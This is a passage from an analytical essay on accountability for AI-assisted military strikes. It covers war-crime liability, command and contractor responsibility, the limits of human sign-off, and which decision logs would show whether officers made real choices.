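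A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the Minab strike and that the strike amounted to the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The mission relied on recklessness, saying that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence" because the United States was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. The United States did not reply to the mission's requests for information. The mission cannot bring criminal cases (CNA, 2026, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*), and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

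If knowing about a risk can make someone guilty, an officer who dismisses an alert about old intelligence is in a worse legal position than one who never saw an alert. This could give officers a reason to prefer software that warns them less. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target limits that incentive, since a military cannot make an attack lawful by turning off the alerts. But turning them off could still make it harder to prove that a particular officer knew about the risk.

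Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors can be criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine does not fit software errors well, because a program cannot commit a crime. If the officer who trusted the program did not commit one either, there is no crime for which a superior could be responsible. A general who knew that officers were approving names in 20 seconds might be guilty if some of those approvals were criminal. If the officers were only careless, the general might be disciplined or lose command, but would probably not be convicted of a war crime.

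Palantir holds that the customer is responsible for the data. This is partly reasonable, because a company that makes software for displaying maps does not survey every street. It is less convincing if the company advertises its software as a way to catch errors, or knows that users believe it will. An honest mistake in the code would not meet the standard for criminal liability for assisting a crime, which generally requires at least knowing that one is helping to commit it. The Rome Statute's general rule on assistance is stricter and requires acting for the purpose of helping.

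Civil claims are also difficult. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from liability for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers that only the contractor knew of. Under that test, a contractor's liability for its software may depend as much on what it told the military about the software's limits as on the code.

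The people who set the harm limit and the range of weights may have the most influence over strikes and the least visible responsibility for them. Abraham's sources said that in the early weeks of the war in Gaza, the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior militant. Their account conflicts with the military's statement that it assesses each strike individually. If a senior officer issued such an allowance, an officer who followed it would still be responsible for launching an excessive attack. But the senior officer would have influenced every strike made under the allowance, and could be responsible for ordering or planning those strikes.

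An engineer who typed in 0.2 as a placeholder that nobody changed is in a different position. The engineer may have expected a lawyer to review the number, and the commander may have assumed that a lawyer already had. A military can prevent this by requiring a named official to take legal advice and approve each limit before anyone uses it. That official would have to explain why the number was reasonable, and the commander would still have to judge the particular strike.

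A state can be responsible for an unlawful strike even if no individual is found guilty. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations where appropriate. Customary law applies a similar rule to states outside the Protocol, such as the United States. The strike must still have broken the law, and a reasonable mistake may not be a violation. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence at Minab showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. If so, the United States would be responsible even if no single officer had known enough to be guilty of a crime.

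### What a signature adds

Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. One of Abraham's sources said that the officer added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval. On this view, the approval makes an attack look legitimate because the military can say that a person decided, even though that person controlled very little.

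The signature can also put the blame in the wrong place. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A lieutenant with 20 seconds per target would be easier to identify and punish than the people who set the pace, cut the review teams or left the databases unconnected, though those people might have done more to cause the deaths.

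Defenders of human approval can reply that removing it would be worse, because everyone involved could then blame someone else or the software. A named decision-maker gives investigators somewhere to start, and an officer who expects to be questioned has a reason to check the strike carefully. The law already places duties on people who decide on attacks, and those duties would be harder to enforce if no such person existed.

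This is a good argument for naming a decision-maker, but the Minab strike shows that naming one achieves little by itself. People planned and launched that strike, yet almost nine months later the Pentagon had not published its findings about who was responsible for what. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the UN mission called for independent investigations and for those responsible to be held to account. Accountability is clear only if someone outside the chain of command can find out who decided and what they knew.

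People should also sign only for what they were able to check. A commander can confirm that they looked at the latest picture of a target and its date, but cannot vouch for thousands of lines of code. An analyst could sign for the age and source of the intelligence, a senior official for the harm limit, and the contractor for a statement of what the software does not check. Each signatory might assume that another has caught a problem, much as some Maven users expected the system to catch stale records. The commander's signature should therefore also confirm that someone has dealt with every open warning about the strike.

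### Records that would show whether the choice was real

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, not in whether a human or a machine decides. That check requires records, and even AI's involvement can stay secret for years.

During the 2019 raid on Islamic State's leader in the Syrian village of Barisha, the Maven software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi reports that the attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who said they had been on their way home from work. The US military rejected the survivor's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Because Maven's role became public only in 2026, nobody outside the military could ask before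 then what the commander had known about the vehicle beyond the software's detection.

A useful record would therefore begin with whether software helped find or recommend the target. If the strike was chosen from a list, the military would also need to keep several other kinds of evidence.

| Record | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The screen as the commander saw it, with the order of strikes, scores and warnings | Whether alternatives and doubts were visible | The commander may not have read it |
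| Removed strikes, the reasons, and who approved the limits and weights | Whether the filter had already made the choice | A stated reason may rest on a wrong estimate |
| Date and source of each picture and estimate | Whether the intelligence was old | Analysts can misread a recent picture |
| Files opened, questions asked and time spent | Whether the commander compared the strikes | An open file proves little, and some discussion happens away from the screen |
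| Warnings dismissed and the reason for the choice, written before the attack | Who accepted which risk, and why | Officers can copy stock phrases |
| What the strike hit and whom it harmed | Whether the estimates were right | Investigators may not reach the site |

Suppose one log shows that an officer approved the headquarters strike after 20 seconds and opened only the first file. Unless the officer had studied the strikes elsewhere, they did not really compare them. Another log shows that an officer spent 18 minutes on the list, opened all three files, asked about the apartment and wrote down why disrupting the enemy's command mattered that night. This is much better evidence of a real choice, but the officer may still have made up their mind in the first minute, so it is harder to confirm a real choice from logs than to identify an empty one.

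Reviewers can learn more from many decisions than from one. They could measure how often an officer chooses the first strike listed when the order is random, and how often the officer refuses every strike. A low refusal rate may mean that the filter works well or that the officer approves everything. The second explanation becomes more likely if later investigations find that the officer approved several strikes based on visibly old intelligence.

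Such logs could reveal informants or show an enemy how to hide, so militaries have reason to restrict who may read them, but they should still keep them. Investigators with security clearance could examine the full record and publish their conclusions without the sensitive details. The unit that carried out the strike should not be able to edit the log. The log should also identify the software version and settings in use, because a later update could otherwise make it impossible to reconstruct the list.

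The military should keep the same records for lists from which the commander chose nothing. If it keeps records only of attacks, a reviewer cannot tell a commander who refused one list in five from one who never refused any.
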